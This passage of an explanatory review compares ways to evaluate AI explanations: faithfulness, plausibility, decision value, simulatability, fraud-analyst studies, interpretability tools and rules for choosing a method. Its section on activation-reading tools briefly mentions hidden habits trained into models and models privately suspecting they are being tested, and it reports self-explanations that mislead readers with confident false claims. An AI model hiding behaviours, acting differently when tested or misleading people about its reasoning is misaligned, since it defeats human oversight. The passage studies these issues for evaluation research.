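The paper therefore keeps plausibility as an intermediate measure. A useful method would give plausible explanations when the AI is right and implausible ones when it is wrong, and developers can measure how strongly plausibility correlates with correctness. For 16 methods applied to brain tumour scans, the correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.4.

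One reply is that the theorem assumes people decide based on plausibility alone. Someone who accepts the AI's suggestions mainly when unsure of their own answer could be more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone, even if the explanations were equally plausible for right and wrong answers.

The paper also assumes that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, so its warning applies even to a choice between two faithful methods. The more convincing one may lead people to accept more of the AI's mistakes. For example, participants in Kayser and colleagues' study preferred text explanations but did worse with them than with saliency maps when the AI's advice was wrong.

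### Explanations that people can act on

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models' self-explanations are highly plausible and could be very useful, even though their faithfulness is questionable. They want researchers to test actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action.

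They argue in part that the usual faithfulness tests don't suit language models. A model may give a different answer when someone runs the same prompt twice or removes a comma, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited word mattered. A model may also keep predicting the same sentiment after the tester removes every emotional word from a review, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

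Faithfulness can still be tested despite these problems, but the tests need to be better. Testers can run each prompt many times and compare the effect of the edit they care about with the effects of harmless edits. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, if an answer stays the same after the reasons given for it are removed, that can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

They also don't propose replacing faithfulness with actionability. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But elsewhere they suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning.

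Both positions can be right because they fit different uses. If a model lists the findings for and against pneumonia, a doctor can check each one against the patient, and it matters little whether those findings drove the model's answer. But an auditor who suspects a hiring model of discrimination needs to know what drove its decisions. A good argument for rejecting a candidate doesn't show that, even if every statement in it is true.

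Herrewijnen and colleagues have not tested their proposal. They suggest experiments that compare people's accuracy, confidence, time and workload with and without self-explanations.

### Starting from the decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They argue that such results are hard to interpret unless researchers know how much any explanation could have helped.

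They ask researchers to specify the decision first: the possible actions, the unknown fact that matters, how likely it is, and a score for each outcome. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores something in between, such as 0.5.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else does best by never doing a biopsy, which scores 0.5. A doctor who always knew who was ill would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Better use of information can therefore add at most 0.2. If only 2% of patients had the disease, the best possible score would be 0.51, and an experiment would find almost no benefit from even an excellent explanation. Guo and colleagues estimated the possible improvement at 0.12 with real hospital data.

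They also prove that a perfect reasoner who can see the input gains nothing from an explanation computed from the input and the model's output, because it contains no new information. Such explanations can help people only because people don't extract everything from the input themselves. This leads to a sequence of checks:

1. Calculate how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the input.
2. Collect people's decisions without explanations, and calculate how much of that gain they already achieve.
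3. If there is room for improvement, test the explanation with people and compare the effect with what was possible.

Guo and colleagues applied these checks to two earlier studies. People were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 points. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations offered little information beyond what their own decisions already reflected, and the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

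The hotel study also shows why a test of decisions can't replace a test of faithfulness. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for LIME's highlights (7 to 13), and the intervals overlap. Random highlights contain no information about what the model used, yet a team that looked only at decisions would have credited them with much of LIME's benefit.

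### Fraud analysts in a realistic setting

Even a study of a real decision can mislead if the experiment simplifies the job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed online purchases that a model had scored for risk, and attributed a gain in accuracy to the explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a new study with the same analysts and explanation methods, but made it more like their daily work:

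- **Fraud rate.** About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in reality. In the earlier study, half were.
- **Options.** Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as well as approving or declining it.
- **Controls.** Some explanations listed random features, and others listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- **Cost of mistakes.** The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a loss of $300, and blocking a legitimate one as a loss of $80.

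TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, two of the methods in the table, are attribution methods for models built from decision trees.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
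| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not appreciably reduce lost revenue. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds. With LIME, analysts had the highest accuracy but also lost the most revenue. Those differences could be due to chance, but high accuracy and high losses can occur together because accuracy counts every mistake equally, however expensive it is.

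Analysts nevertheless said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. They reported less confidence with random and irrelevant explanations than with real ones, but whether the explanations were real or fake made no visible difference to their decisions. They saw the fake explanations last, so the order may have affected both their confidence ratings and the results.

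The new measure of cost can't be the only reason the two studies' results differ, since explanations did not improve plain accuracy in the new study either. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several conditions at once and did not test them separately. Their study could also have been too small to detect moderate effects. Each row of the table covers 500 purchases, of which only about 75 would be fraudulent, so even the fall in fraud caught from 49% to 39% could be due to chance.

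### The case for preference

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. Suppose a detailed explanation raises accuracy by 10 points for people who read it, but only 30% of them do. A simpler one raises accuracy by 5 points, and 80% of people read it. Averaged over everyone, the detailed explanation raises accuracy by 3 points and the simpler one by 4. An experiment that made everyone read the explanations would still favour the detailed one.

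Faithful explanations can also be too technical to use. In Arora and colleagues' study, people learned little about a classifier from highlights based on its actual weights. If people dislike an explanation because they can't follow it, their dislike is useful information.

One reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post on decision-based evaluation, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, argued that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to rely on a black box, even a very accurate one. Explanations could then increase the use of a helpful system, even if people made slightly worse decisions with them than with the AI alone.

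Another reader argued that explanations can be a matter of respect. Suppose an AI counsellor advises a student against majoring in physics, explaining that she would probably regret it because the department mistreats women. She might enrol anyway, out of indignation. Her decision would score worse in an evaluation that measured only regret, although she may have good reasons for it. Hullman agrees that a full account of explanations should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly.

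These are good reasons to care whether people accept and use explanations, but preference surveys measure that only indirectly. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, for example, people may have preferred the ingredient lists partly because they could skip them. A developer can measure use more directly by recording how often people open an explanation and whether they still do after a few weeks. Respect is also a poor argument for pleasing but false explanations, because a loan applicant who gets an invented reason can't challenge the real one.

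### Predicting the model as common ground

A test of how well people predict a model measures what they can do with an explanation. The correct answers depend on the model, so an explanation can't succeed just by sounding sensible. Mayne and colleagues use such a test to measure faithfulness. Their score, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in predictions that explanations achieve. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% removes half of the errors, so the gain is 50%, while a rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of only 10%. However, when accuracy without explanations is close to 100%, a few lucky guesses can change the gain a lot.

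The choice of related questions matters too. If a question is too similar to the original, the explanation adds nothing, and if it is too different, the test mostly measures what the reader knows about the model's general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. Using real records avoids a problem with artificial edits, which can produce patients who make no medical sense.

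The gains of 11% to 37% for the 18 models correspond to rises in accuracy of only 4 to 11 percentage points. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, so a good result in one area may not carry over to another. Random variation in the models' answers also limits the possible gain. For two of the models, a perfect predictor could have achieved gains of only 78% and 91%, but the actual gains were about 35% for both.

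An average gain can hide explanations that do harm. Highly misleading explanations, which fooled all five predictors, made up about 15% of explanations from the smallest model and about 7% of those from the leading models, including 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. An evaluator in a high-stakes setting needs the share of highly misleading explanations as well as the average gain.

The gain also reflects more than faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations produced only slightly larger average gains than other models' explanations did (30% to 36%, depending on the model family, compared with 28% to 33%). So a writer with no access to the model's computation could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

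The other models' explanations may have helped because different models often produce their outputs for similar reasons, or because any sensible explanation reminds the reader which features usually matter. Either way, the 2 to 4 point advantage of a model's own explanations is more specific evidence of faithfulness than the whole gain.

### When a language model takes the test

Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors because testing thousands of explanations on people would be slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, examines what can go wrong with this approach. It used four small open models as readers to predict the output of text classifiers.

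On several datasets, readers scored above 70% from only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 50%. To reach 70%, it also had to match 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The readers did this without any examples or explanations, perhaps because the same texts confused both them and the classifier. Explanations changed few of their predictions. In a test with medical professions, one method associated dentists with teeth and dentistry, while another gave academic words that counted against "dentist". A reader scored 71.2% with both.

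Hiding the class names creates a different problem. When "surgeon" became "Class 0", the best-scoring explanation just named the class, so readers learned which label meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier worked.

Mayne and colleagues subtract the reader's accuracy without explanations, so explanations get no credit for answers the reader would have got right anyway. A gain near zero could still mean either that the explanation was uninformative or that the reader didn't use it. The paper recommends several readers, unfamiliar tasks, many items that the model gets wrong, and a control explanation that reveals only the label. The language models it used as readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

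*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* uses simulated readers more modestly, to screen explanation methods before a human study. It trains a separate model on the same information that participants would see. If this model can't learn to do the task from an explanation, people probably can't either, and researchers can drop the method without paying for a study. A success is less conclusive, because a model can combine dozens of numbers at once and a person can't.

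### Tools that read a model's internal state

An explanation can be based on a model's internal state instead of being written by the model. In August 2026, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues) tested three tools that produce such explanations by interpreting activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

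The researchers first collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 gave the output range of the function randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

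Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google.

The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. An explanation can therefore contain accurate information about a model's internal state without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

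In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools helped investigators find hidden habits that researchers had trained into a model. That training tends to leave unusual content in the activations, but natural behaviours may not. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit they could simply try. The tools matter more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Failure on the easier questions suggests that the tools may also fail on the harder ones, but doesn't prove it.

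The researchers also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped weak readers make predictions but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The same explanation can therefore score well or badly depending on who reads it.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, but the tests differed. Karvonen and colleagues compared yes/no predictions by two small models after training, while Mayne and colleagues compared written explanations by larger models without such training.

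### A weighted average or a staged rule

A developer with several imperfect measures still has to choose a method. Suppose a bank is comparing three methods for explaining its loan model. Story produces a fluent paragraph, Chart shows the main features as bars, and Ledger lists every feature with its weight. The bank measures faithfulness as the share of planted cues that a method identifies, usefulness as the normalised gain when loan officers predict the model's output, and preference as the share of officers who rank the method first.

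| Method | Faithfulness | Prediction gain | Preference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 40% | 20% | 70% | 43.3% |
| Chart | 80% | 24% | 20% | 41.3% |
| Ledger | 90% | 22% | 10% | 40.7% |

A simple average chooses Story, because its popularity makes up for missing most of the planted cues. A staged rule doesn't allow that trade:

1. Reject any method with less than 70% faithfulness.
2. Test the others with people. Keep the most useful method and any other within 5 points of it, provided that they beat having no explanation.
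3. Choose the one that people prefer.

Story fails the first stage. Chart and Ledger have similar gains, so the bank uses preference to decide between them and chooses Chart. The next table shows how changes to the example affect the result under each rule.

| Change | Weighted average | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Story | Chart |
| Faithfulness gets half of the weight, the others a quarter each | Ledger | Chart |
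| Each measure runs from 0 (worst method) to 1 (best) before averaging | Chart | Chart |
| Preferences are 60%, 30% and 10% | Chart | Chart |
| Ledger's gain is 32% | Ledger | Ledger |
| The faithfulness limit is 85% | Story | Ledger |
| The faithfulness limit is 35% | Story | Story |

The average depends on the weights and on the scales of the measures. In the original scores, preference varies by 60 points and prediction gain by only 4, so prediction gain hardly affects the average. The staged rule avoids this problem, but its result depends heavily on the limits chosen. For example, a bank that set the faithfulness limit at 35% would choose Story instead.

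There is no standard limit. Baer and colleagues found a possible limit for one artificial task, but it may not apply to loans. The bank would have to consider how much harm a wrong explanation could do. It would also need enough data to apply the limit, because a score of 80% on 50 planted cues has a 95% interval of about 69% to 91%. With 200 cues, the interval would be about 74% to 86%, which lies entirely above 70%.

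The rule also assumes that the bank's test measures faithfulness. Faithfulness tests often disagree, so it is safer to use several and investigate any explanation method that passes some and fails others. Averaging the results would hide these disagreements.

The second stage needs to resemble the real job. If loan officers will use the explanations to approve or refuse loans, predicting the model's output is only a proxy for that task, and the officers' preferences and performance may change when they make the decisions themselves. The test should also include cases where the model is wrong, with those results reported separately. Otherwise, two methods could look equally useful overall even though one leads people to accept more of the model's mistakes, and people might then prefer the more persuasive method.

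The bank can use preference to choose a single method only if most people prefer the same one. If they are divided, the bank could offer both methods or adapt the format to each user, as Silva and colleagues did.

Finally, the rule applies only when an explanation has to be faithful to be useful, as it does for an auditor. A doctor who uses an AI's text as a list of arguments needs the arguments to be correct, so a check of their factual accuracy should replace the faithfulness screen.

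A weighted average makes more sense when every method is faithful enough and the results share a unit. A fraud team, for example, can put a price on both lost revenue and analysts' time, then choose the option with the lowest total cost. Showing no explanation is worth including as an option, because in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the risk score alone had both the lowest loss and the fastest decisions.
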